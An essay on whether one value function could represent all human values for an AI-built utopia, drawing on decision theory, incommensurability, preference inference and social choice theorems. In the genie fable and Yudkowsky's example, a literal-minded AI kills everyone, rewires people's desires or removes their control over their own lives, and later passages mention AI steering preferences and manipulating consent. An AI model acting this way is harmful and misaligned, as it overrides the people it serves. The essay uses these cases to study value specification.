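# A universal human value function for an AI-guided utopia, and the values such a utopia might remove

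## The two questions and the terms they use

A value function is a rule that gives every possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. A universal value function would be one such rule for all of humanity. Writers on advanced AI became interested in the idea because some of them expect machines that could remake the world, and whoever builds such a machine will have to give it some account of what people value. This raises two questions. Can one function represent what everybody values? And would a utopia, meaning a world arranged to be as good as possible, still have room for things people value now, such as courage, achievement and being needed?

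Suppose an AI with the power to reshape the world is instructed only to make it as good as possible. It first ends hunger and most diseases, and few people object. In one possible future after that, called Ease, machines do all the work and nobody is ever in danger. In another, called Effort, people still build, farm and nurse one another, and some of them fail or get hurt. A third, called Today, is the present world left alone. The instruction doesn't determine whether the AI should build Ease or Effort. To choose, the AI needs a ranking of futures from some other source.

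Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) present the problem as a fable in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. A genie announces that it will return in fifty years and will then enforce, across the universe and until the end of time, whatever consistent set of moral principles it is given. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent theory it hears. The genie has immense power and takes every rule literally. If it is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, all repeating the same blissful moment. If it is told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If it is told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easiest to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground.

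Asking people what they want does not help much either. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men were shown photographs of two faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected.

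Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from such cases that human values are complex and hard to specify. That seems right, but the claim is weaker than it may look. The fable works only because readers recoil from the looping minds, so it relies on some agreement about what is bad. And a function that nobody can write down may still exist. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that humans have a great many separate values, points out that a function can have as many terms as it needs. Muehlhauser and Helm even speculate that each person may have something like a hidden value function in the part of the brain that handles deliberate, goal-directed choice, with cruder habits masking it in behaviour.

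Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* whose values an AI should follow and who has the right to decide. He separates a minimal aim, to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid disasters, from a maximal one, to align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. An AI-guided utopia is close to the most extreme form of the maximal aim.

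### What the numbers mean

Economists and philosophers usually call a value function a utility function. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward, "value function" instead means an estimate of future reward. The numbers a value function assigns can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal numbers give only the order, so scoring Ease 3, Effort 2 and Today 1 is equivalent to scoring them 100, 7 and 0. Cardinal numbers also give the relative size of the gaps, so one can tell whether Effort is closer to Ease or to Today.

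Anyone who acts under uncertainty needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet scores 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella guarantees 4 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. An AI with only an ordinal ranking of futures would likewise be unable to decide whenever a project might fail.

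Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to use lotteries to measure the gaps between ranked options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holiday destinations, and the same method applies to futures. Suppose Mira ranks Ease above Effort and Effort above Today, and can choose between Effort for certain and a lottery that yields Ease with some probability and Today otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of Ease is 3/4, then Effort lies three quarters of the way from Today to Ease on her scale. With Today at 0 and Ease at 1, Effort gets 3/4, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. With Today at 1 and Ease at 5, Effort gets 4. The zero and unit of her scale are arbitrary, and the other values follow from them. Her neighbour's zero and unit are arbitrary too, so nobody can compare Mira's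 numbers with his without a further assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a cardinal function of this kind can represent a person's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

1. Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are exactly equally good.
2. Transitivity: if Ease is at least as good as Effort, and Effort at least as good as Today, then Ease is at least as good as Today.
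3. Continuity: if Effort ranks between Ease and Today, some lottery over Ease and Today is exactly as good as Effort.
4. Independence: if Ease is at least as good as Effort, it stays so when one mixes both with the same chance of the same third outcome.

Transitivity has the best-known defence. Someone who prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with what he started with and less money. Continuity looks wrong to people who insist that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, though the same people accept a small risk of death when they cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence describes people's actual choices less well. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Under independence, removing the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options should not change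 their preference, but many of them switch to the riskier option. The economist Maurice Allais introduced this pattern in the 1950s, and theorists still dispute whether it is a mistake.

Completeness is the most important axiom for a universal value function. Even an ordinal function requires completeness and transitivity, while only a cardinal function also requires continuity and independence. Completeness also seems the least like a requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If the two have no common measure, philosophers call the values incommensurable, and a person who declines to rank them need not be making an error.

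### Three meanings of "universal"

Someone who says there is a universal value function could mean any of three things, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

On the shared reading, people already have the same value function and disagree only about facts and methods. This is a claim about human psychology, so surveys and fieldwork can provide evidence for or against it. On the combined reading, people's values differ, and a fair procedure combines them into the universal function. On the correct reading, the function represents what is good regardless of what anyone thinks. The philosopher John Broome understands utility in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes a higher number to mean that an outcome is objectively better, whereas most decision theorists take it to mean that someone prefers the outcome.

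If a perfect survey found that half of humanity ranks Ease above Effort and the other half ranks Effort above Ease, it would refute the shared reading. The combined reading could still hold, because a fair procedure might declare a tie or count how strongly each side feels. The correct reading could also hold, because half of humanity may be wrong. A proof that no procedure for combining values meets every reasonable standard of fairness would count against the combined reading, unless people turned out to agree already and there were no differences to resolve. A philosopher who persuaded everyone that there are no objective values would defeat the correct reading but not the other two.

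The real evidence is patchier than an imaginary survey. Gabriel reports a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 documents on the ethics of AI and found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. This supports the shared reading less than it seems to, because the documents diverged on what the principles mean and to whom they apply. The largest proportion of the codes also came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Human rights show a similar pattern. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but limited scope, whereas rights to goods and services offer more guidance but have less support. So agreement seems to run out at about the point where the ranking of futures would have to begin, since almost everyone can agree that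 an AI must not torture people without sharing a view of Ease and Effort.

Gabriel advises against looking for the correct function. He thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory captures the whole truth, since each of the main Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. He adds that even someone who had found the truth could not reliably convince others with evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful AI would mean imposing it on them. I think the second objection is the weightier one, as it would be for any political proposal, but it is a reason not to install a correct function and doesn't affect whether one exists.

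He recommends instead searching for principles that people with different moralities could each accept as fair, possibly for different reasons. He suggests three ways to find them: drawing on an existing consensus such as human rights, asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position or beliefs, and voting with public discussion. This is similar to the combined reading, except that such principles set limits and priorities and need not rank every possible future. A set of them could therefore be fair and widely accepted without being a value function.

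### The two arguments

The doubt about whether a universal value function exists can take the form of an argument about ranking:

1. An AI that is to make the world as good as possible needs a complete ranking of futures.
2. Human values supply no complete ranking.
3. So any complete ranking that people give the AI adds something to human values or drops something from them.

The "or" in the conclusion covers two different situations. If Mira has no view on whether literacy matters more than longevity, a ranking that puts literacy first adds a preference she didn't have and contradicts nothing she believes. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, allow a rational person to have gaps in her preferences as long as they could be filled without breaking the other rules. But if Mira puts Ease first and her neighbour puts Effort first, any ranking of the two overrules at least one of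 them. Dropping is the more serious charge, and only a conflict, within a person or between people, can establish it.

The second premise also changes with the reading of "universal". A defender of the shared reading has to show that people's common values have no gaps, and a defender of the combined reading has to show that some fair procedure fills those gaps. On the reading where "universal" means correct, it may not matter that people's values give no complete ranking, as long as the truth about value does. The AI's ranking would then leave out some of what people value, and the defender would reply that people were mistaken to value those things.

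The other argument concerns loss:

1. Some things that people value can exist only under conditions such as danger, scarcity, wrongdoing or need.
2. A utopia abolishes those conditions.
3. So building a utopia removes some things that people value.

Dependent values are goods that require something bad, as courage requires danger and forgiveness requires a wrong. Yudkowsky comes close to the loss argument when he warns of a superintelligence that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except control over our own lives. In his example, the designers left a value out by mistake, but the loss argument would apply even if they had left nothing out. A value function can give courage its full weight, subtract the loss, and still rank Ease highest because ending danger is worth more. The argument's conclusion can therefore be true even if utopia is the best world available.

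Its second premise can be challenged using the definition of utopia. If courage and achievement matter enough, the best possible world keeps some danger and some unfinished work, and is more like Effort than Ease. Whether they matter enough depends on how they are weighed against other values, which connects the two arguments. If human values contain no common measure for courage and safety, nobody can say whether the safety gained by abolishing danger is worth the courage lost.

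### Whether an AI needs a complete ranking

The ranking argument rests on a disputable picture of AI. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly describe a future machine whose goals consist of a utility function over states of the world, not the reinforcement learners of their own day. Developers of current language models do not give them such a function. They train a network on large amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour with feedback, often using a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs. Any goals the model ends up with result from this training, and nobody specified them as a ranking of futures.

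More capable systems might behave more like utility maximisers. A forum post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, separates the hypothesis that the first AI of human-level generality will behave as if it maximised some utility function from the hypothesis that systems far beyond human level will do so more and more. The post suggests that the pressures towards consistency, such as the sure losses of a trader with circular preferences, grow roughly with capability. A commenter objects that every program behaves as if it maximised some function. If so, the "as if" claim is trivially true and gives no reason to think that anyone must supply a complete ranking in advance.

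Designers could also aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. Gabriel mentions satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods, and "quantilizers", AI designs that may be indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. An AI with this aim can ignore most comparisons between futures.

Even an AI instructed to make the world as good as possible only has to find a future that no other future beats, which is less than the ranking argument assumes. The order of the thousands of futures below it doesn't matter. If only one future is unbeaten according to human values, gaps in the rest of the ranking are harmless. If several are unbeaten, including Ease and Effort, the AI has to choose among them for a reason that human values did not provide. A defender of the argument can therefore drop the demand for a complete ranking and keep most of the conclusion, as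 long as human values leave gaps among the best futures.

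## Whether one person's values form a value function

If human values leave gaps among the best futures, one person's values should already have such gaps. Suppose Mira is twenty and can become a painter or a biologist. She knows a good deal about both lives, and neither seems better to her. She may not think they are equally good either. In that case no pair of numbers describes her view, since equal numbers would mean the lives are equally good and unequal numbers would mean one is better.

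### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz made this point in 1986 with a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang later named it the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives her version of the steps. Applied to Mira, it runs:

1. The life of art is neither better nor worse than the life of science.
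2. The life of art with a slightly better studio is better than the life of art without it.
3. The life of art with the better studio is still not better than the life of science.
4. So the life of art and the life of science were not equally good.

Suppose both lives score 10. The better studio has to raise the score for art, say to 10.1, so Mira should now choose art, but she still doesn't think it is better. If science had scored 10.2 all along, art would still score lower even with the better studio, but then science was better from the start, which contradicts the first premise. Of any two numbers, one is higher or they are equal, so no scoring fits all three premises, and Mira's ranking violates completeness.

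The same thing can happen with futures. If Mira has no view on whether Ease is better than Effort, adding a pleasant park to Ease is unlikely to give her one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case, in which a person must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

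### Ignorance, vagueness, parity and incomparability

Mira may hesitate only because she doesn't know enough. If she could see both lives in full, she might find that science scores 10, art 8 and art with the better studio 8.1. In that case a complete ranking exists, but she doesn't know it. This is plausible for careers, which people choose long before they know how things will turn out. It is less plausible when little is unknown, as in Chang's comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Scholars have studied their work for centuries, yet it seems wrong to call either man more creative or to call them exactly equal.

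John Broome and others explain such cases as vagueness instead. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. "Better" may have similar borderline cases. On this view it is neither true nor false that science is the better life for Mira, whereas on Raz's view it is false. The vagueness view has the advantage of assuming less, since everyone already accepts that words are vague. Broome also argued that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, but his argument depends on a principle about comparatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have found many counterexamples to that principle.

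Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal, in which case she calls them "on a par". To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly worse than Mozart, and so comparable to him. She claims that a small difference along one dimension cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable to every sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. This argument resembles the puzzle in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, where many steps that each look safe can lead to a false conclusion.

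Finally, the two lives may be incomparable, meaning that no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equal to", holds between their values. Raz thinks some relationships depend on people regarding certain options as incomparable. When someone offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month, the man is indignant. Raz's explanation is that anyone who compares the value of the two is incapable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than the money, since he denies that people who take the money act against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on social conventions such as marriage. If Raz is right, though, a function that priced companionship in money would misdescribe what the man values, whatever price it used.

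Only the ignorance reading leaves Mira with a single value function for an AI to discover. If "better" is vague, many functions fit her values and none is definitely the right one. If the lives are on a par or incomparable, a function that ranks them adds something to her values. Chang holds that a choice needs some positive relation between the options to justify it, so Mira may pick either life if they are on a par, but has no objectively rational choice if they are incomparable. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the option she chooses is not worse than another.

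### Money pumps

Some theorists think that an agent with gaps in its ranking will eventually make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They rely on money pumps, which are sequences of trades with this result. In the best-known example, a trader with circular preferences pays for every exchange and ends up with what he started with.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that a fair test must let the trader know all the offers in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. A trader who looks ahead would refuse some of the exchanges, so Gustafsson builds versions in which even that trader loses money, and argues that circular preferences are irrational.

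Mira's preferences are incomplete, not circular, so exploiting them requires a different pump. Suppose she has a place at an art school with a good studio. She can exchange it for a place on a biology course, then exchange that for a place at an art school with a poor studio. She has no preference between biology and either art place, so she may make both exchanges. If she does, she ends up with a poor studio when she could have kept a good one.

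But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Mira may still go into biology, but having given up the good art place, she will refuse the poor one. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows the offers in advance, plans ahead and has transitive preferences. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it forbade an option worse than the good art place and left her only with one that was worse still. Because her preferences are transitive, both would be worse than the good art place, and Mira, knowing the offers in advance, would never have given it up.

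Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, so the good studio Mira gave up is irrelevant once it is gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the policy's success gives reason to doubt that assumption. Broome, who also doubts that incommensurable options are common, gives a reason why Mira's past might matter. If she chooses biology over a good art place, she also chooses it over a worse one. She can change her mind later, but then she should disown her earlier choice. Her state is puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once.

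Gustafsson and Thornley also differ in that Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will come to behave like maximisers of a single function. An AI that keeps a record of the options it has turned down can avoid the loss even if Gustafsson is right about rationality. So if pressure towards consistency grows with capability, as some writers expect, it may remove circular preferences but not gaps in preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

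### A set of functions

A set of value functions can represent an incomplete ranking. One option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it the higher number. Suppose Mira cares about beauty and discovery, and that any weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.6 fits her values, with the rest on discovery. The scores below are invented.

| Life | Beauty | Discovery | Value with weight 0.4 on beauty | Value with weight 0.6 on beauty |
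|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Art with a better studio | 11 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Science | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The better studio improves the life of art at every weight, so it is a real improvement. Science scores higher than both lives of art at a weight of 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6, so neither life of art is better or worse than science. If the life of art had a beauty score above 14, it would beat science at every permitted weight. An AI using these weights could therefore calculate how much the life of art must improve to rank above science.

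What each function in the set represents depends on what caused the gap. If "better" is vague, each function is one way of making it precise. If the options are on a par, each function can stand for one permissible set of preferences. This follows the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, on which one option is better than another when preferring it is rationally required, and two are on a par when preferring either is rationally permissible. If Mira is merely ignorant, each function is a guess about the truth, and an AI could give each guess a probability and average them into a single function. Averaging makes much less sense in the other two cases, because there is no true weight to be uncertain about.

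The set can also guide choices under risk, though the result is slightly odd. Caspar Hare described the problem in 2010. One ticket gives Mira an improved life of art if a coin lands heads and an equally improved life of science if it lands tails. Another gives her ordinary science on heads and ordinary art on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't say that the first ticket gave her a better life than the second would have, because the improvement is too small to settle the comparison between art and science. Yet if improved science has a discovery score of 11, the first ticket has an expected value of 6.5 at every permitted weight and the second has 6. Hare thinks she should choose the first ticket, and the rule that every function must agree gives the same answer.

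### Whether an arbitrary choice misrepresents anyone

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that sets of this kind only postpone the problem. Spizzirri grants that they can represent plural values, but an AI must eventually do one thing. When several options remain and no other option beats them, the AI can apply a hidden weighting, which puts the values on a common scale after all. It can choose arbitrarily, but in Spizzirri's view it can then no longer claim to be following human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which takes too long and shows only what that person chose, from which we can't infer what ought to happen.

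Slightly improving one option can show whether a choice reflects a hidden weighting. Thornley uses this test to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can persist after the improvement. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may stay torn when a dollar comes with the egg. If an AI tosses a coin to choose between art and science, and still does so after the art studio improves, it isn't treating them as equal. So an agent can choose without weighing the options against each other.

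The coin toss doesn't conflict with Mira's values either, since she thinks neither life is worse. But if an AI advised a million people like Mira and steered them all into science, its advice would favour science although none of them did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers or social structures in this way, before those people have formed a preference. Tossing a separate coin for each person would avoid this bias. That isn't possible for the choice between Ease and Effort, because there is only one world and everybody gets the same result.

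Mira can also complain that the choice was hers to make. Chang thinks that when a person's existing reasons don't decide between options, she can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason to stay with it. If so, an AI that tosses the coin for Mira gets her values right but takes away her chance to make that commitment. This is also a reply to Spizzirri's objection to asking people. If Mira's values leave the choice open, her answer can settle it without revealing a hidden ranking. Asking would take too long in Spizzirri's example, a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against safety in case after case, but the choice among the few best futures comes up much less often.

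One could instead fill the gap with a further preference about how to settle conflicts between values. Spizzirri replies that such preferences are values too and will also conflict, so settling them takes further preferences, and this regress either never ends or ends arbitrarily. But if Mira and everyone else affected were content to settle the conflict by a coin toss, the regress would end in a way they all accept. Spizzirri is right that nothing guarantees such agreement.

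### Preferences that change with time and context

The discussion so far has started from Mira's preferences, which have some gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are basic enough to start from. They think people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as beauty, health and honesty. In their model, a person evaluates the options under each concept, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. How far she can combine them depends on the context. Most people can trade price against quality when they buy groceries, and a single function may describe those choices well enough. The same people may have no way of trading political freedom against security. Since they accept numerical scores only for narrow tasks, ranking whole futures is about the least promising use for such scores.

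Preferences also change. People learn what they enjoy, get used to what is available and sometimes set out to acquire a taste, for example by taking up an art to appreciate it better. Learning is the easiest of these to handle, because an AI could try to work out what Mira would want if she knew more. But at fifty she might care less about discovery and more about her family without having corrected any mistake, so neither her younger nor her older values would be better informed. An AI that serves her current preferences has a reason to make them easier to satisfy, and averaging over her life requires weights for her past and future selves that nobody knows how to set.

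A person's values could change over time and still form a value function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a utility function can cover long sequences of events, so it could score whole lives, including changes of mind. Values that people form only when asked are harder to fit into such a function. If Mira works out her view of Ease only when someone asks her, and different wording would have led her to a different view, there was no earlier view for the function to represent. Spizzirri adds that concepts can shift as AI changes the world. For example, "consent" may mean explicit approval when developers train an assistant. Once users have grown attached to the assistant, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the old definition no longer separates free consent from manipulated consent.

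### What behaviour reveals

An AI might try to skip these questions by inferring Mira's values from her behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's values. They model a person as a reward function, which scores her actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all her skill, laziness and bias. Both are unknown to an observer, who sees only the behaviour they produce together.

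Suppose Mira paints every morning. She may value painting and do what she values, hate painting and always do what she values least, or value nothing and paint out of habit. Each account can predict everything she does. For any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly her behaviour. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows what she would do in every situation. Her saying that she loves painting doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against her values would say the same.

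Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. Changing "Mira pursues what she values" to "Mira avoids what she values" adds very little code, because it only requires reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back. Some absurd accounts are even shorter than the sensible one. An account on which Mira values doing exactly what she does needs only a description of her behaviour, while a realistic one has to describe both her values and her biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because a program's length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

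An AI's regret is the value it loses by not following the best plan. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if an AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever plan it follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. To do better, the AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or rationality that observation can't supply. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

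Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. An observer who accepts it will conclude that Mira likes painting, and that when she loses at chess she wanted to win but didn't look far enough ahead. This may well be the right way to understand people, but the observer assumed it rather than learning it from Mira's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't settle whether Mira has a value function. It implies that anyone who claims to have inferred one from her behaviour has also judged what counts as a mistake.

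### The argument from evolution

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nobody could write down a complete value function. He says natural selection gave organisms many separate mechanisms that stand in for one by rejecting bad actions before they do harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Humans have many of these mechanisms, some bodily and some cultural, which evolved at different times and respond to different situations. A person eats freely when hungry but remembers his diet when less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes people adaptable, because one concern can check another.

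He also argues, on computational grounds, that specifying a complete utility function is impossible. Even a purchase can involve price, safety, beauty, reliability and an open-ended list of other considerations. Someone who stopped at 24 criteria would still have to score each option on all of them and decide how to combine the scores, and the combination may not be a simple sum. In the world at large, the variables interact, and there are too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to evaluate.

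The computational argument establishes less than that. A short rule can define a function that no one could ever tabulate. For example, the rules of chess fix which positions are won, lost or drawn under perfect play, though nobody can list the value of every position. Heylighen's account of the mechanisms is a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that human values contain no such short rule. Even so, the dieter's inconsistency might disappear if eating when hungry and eating when full counted as different outcomes. Gustafsson warns that dividing outcomes finely enough can make any behaviour look consistent, so he would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. It can be rational to care whether one is hungry, so the dieter may have consistent values after all, but this doesn't narrow Mira's gap between art and science.

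Heylighen thinks AI doesn't need an explicit value function, because language models learn human values from their training texts and apply them case by case, much as people do. This may work well in situations like those people have written about from experience. There is less reason to trust it for a choice between Ease and Effort, since no one has lived in either.

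## Combining many people's values into one ranking

Even if everyone had a complete and consistent ranking of futures, an AI would still have to combine billions of rankings into one. The obvious method, majority voting, can fail with only three people.

### A majority cycle

In a third ideal society, Garden, people live in small settlements and leave most of the planet to wild nature. Mira, her neighbour Tomas and their friend Ada rank the three societies as follows.

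| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Ease | Effort | Garden |
| Tomas | Effort | Garden | Ease |
| Ada | Garden | Ease | Effort |

Mira and Ada prefer Ease to Effort, Mira and Tomas prefer Effort to Garden, and Tomas and Ada prefer Garden to Ease. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a circle, although no individual's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

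Voting on the societies in pairs would produce a winner, but the order of the votes would decide which, because the society left out of the first vote always wins the second. For example, if the first vote is between Ease and Effort, Ease wins and then loses to Garden, but if it is between Effort and Garden, Effort wins and then loses to Ease.

The three people may still have values in common. If they all prefer any of the three societies to Today, they disagree only about the top of the ranking, but that is where an AI looking for the best future has to choose. Cycles are also far from inevitable. If a large number of voters each ranked three options by picking one of the six possible orders at random, no option would beat both others in about 9% of votes. And if everyone judged societies by one quality, such as the amount of danger, and preferred those closer to their own ideal amount,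 majorities would never cycle. But ideal societies differ in so many ways that people are unlikely to judge them by only one.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked around 1950 whether any other rule would do better. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking and return a ranking for the group. With at least two people, a finite population and at least three options, he proved that no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

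1. The rule works for any consistent rankings that people happen to have.
2. The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence).
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group's ranking follows whatever everyone else thinks.

Majority voting fails the second condition, and dictatorship satisfies the first four.

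The proof starts with a group that always gets its way when its members agree, and shrinks it. The third condition makes the whole population such a group. Suppose Mira and Tomas together also form one, and everyone else ranks the societies as Ada does. Mira and Tomas both prefer Effort to Garden, so Effort is above Garden in the combined ranking. If Ease is also above Garden, Mira has prevailed against everyone else, since only she prefers Ease to Garden. If it isn't, Garden ranks at least as high as Ease, and since Effort is above Garden, transitivity puts Effort above Ease. Tomas has then prevailed against everyone else, since only he prefers Effort to Ease.

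Someone who prevails on one pair can prevail on all of them. Suppose Mira has prevailed in ranking Ease above Garden. By independence, she would prevail again whatever people thought of Effort. Now let her rank Ease first, Garden second and Effort third, while everyone else puts Garden first and ranks the other two in any order. The group puts Ease above Garden because Mira does, and Garden above Effort because everyone does, so it puts Ease above Effort. The others' views on Ease and Effort made no difference, so Mira decides that pair too. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. In a larger population, Mira and Tomas could each stand for millions of people, and repeating the argument would split the powerful group until only one person remained, the dictator.

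The theorem is relevant to the combined reading of "universal", in which a fair procedure produces the value function. It shows that no procedure using only rankings can meet every condition for every possible population. A satisfactory ranking could still exist for the actual population, whose rankings might not produce a cycle.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's result may not apply to AI systems because it assumes that nobody can compare different people's preferences and that the rule must give people no incentive to misreport them. Only the first assumption is relevant to Arrow's theorem. Strategic misreporting is the subject of a separate theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, and an AI that could read everyone's true ranking would still face Arrow's problem.

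### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Tomas puts Ease last, but his ranking doesn't show whether he would find it slightly dull or unbearable. Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's impossibility arises because rankings contain so little information. He proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if lotteries are used to measure the strength of each person's preferences, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are still arbitrary.

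Arrow's impossibility theorem no longer holds if someone can make interpersonal comparisons, meaning judgements that one person gains more from something than another loses. Suppose that on a common scale Mira scores Ease 10, Effort 9 and Garden 8, Tomas scores Effort 10, Garden 9 and Ease 0, and Ada scores Garden 10, Ease 9 and Effort 6. Majorities still prefer Ease to Effort, Effort to Garden and Garden to Ease, but the totals are 27 for Garden, 25 for Effort and 19 for Ease. Adding comparable scores always gives a complete and transitive ranking. This ranking respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the order of any two futures depends only on people's scores for those two.

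The economist John Harsanyi had already shown in 1955 that a sum follows from fairly modest premises. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then the social value of a future x must be a weighted sum of people's values for it, give or take a constant:

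W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

If society also prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

Because society is indifferent whenever everyone is, social value can depend only on people's scores. A coin toss between two futures gives each person the average of her two scores, and by the axioms it gives society the average of its two scores. The function from people's scores to society's score therefore always turns averages into averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because Harsanyi took one fixed set of preferences, while Arrow wanted a rule for every possible set.

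Each premise has critics. People who don't rank some options against each other don't satisfy the axioms. The economist Peter Diamond objected to applying independence, the fourth von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, to society. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and each scores 1 with it and 0 without it, the total is 1 whether a doctor chooses one of them or tosses a coin. Yet the coin toss seems fairer. Unanimity also carries less weight when people disagree about the facts. For example, two rivals may both favour a duel because each expects to win.

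Even someone who accepts all the premises needs another basis for choosing the weights. Suppose two people, P and Q, score futures X, Y and Z.

| Future | P | Q | Sum | Q times 3 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Y has the highest total in the first sum. Multiplying Q's scores by 3 changes none of Q's choices, even between lotteries, but it gives Z the highest total. X wins if the multiplier is below 0.8, Y wins if it is between 0.8 and 1.2, and Z wins if it is above 1.2. So any of the three can be the best future, depending on a number that P's and Q's preferences don't determine.

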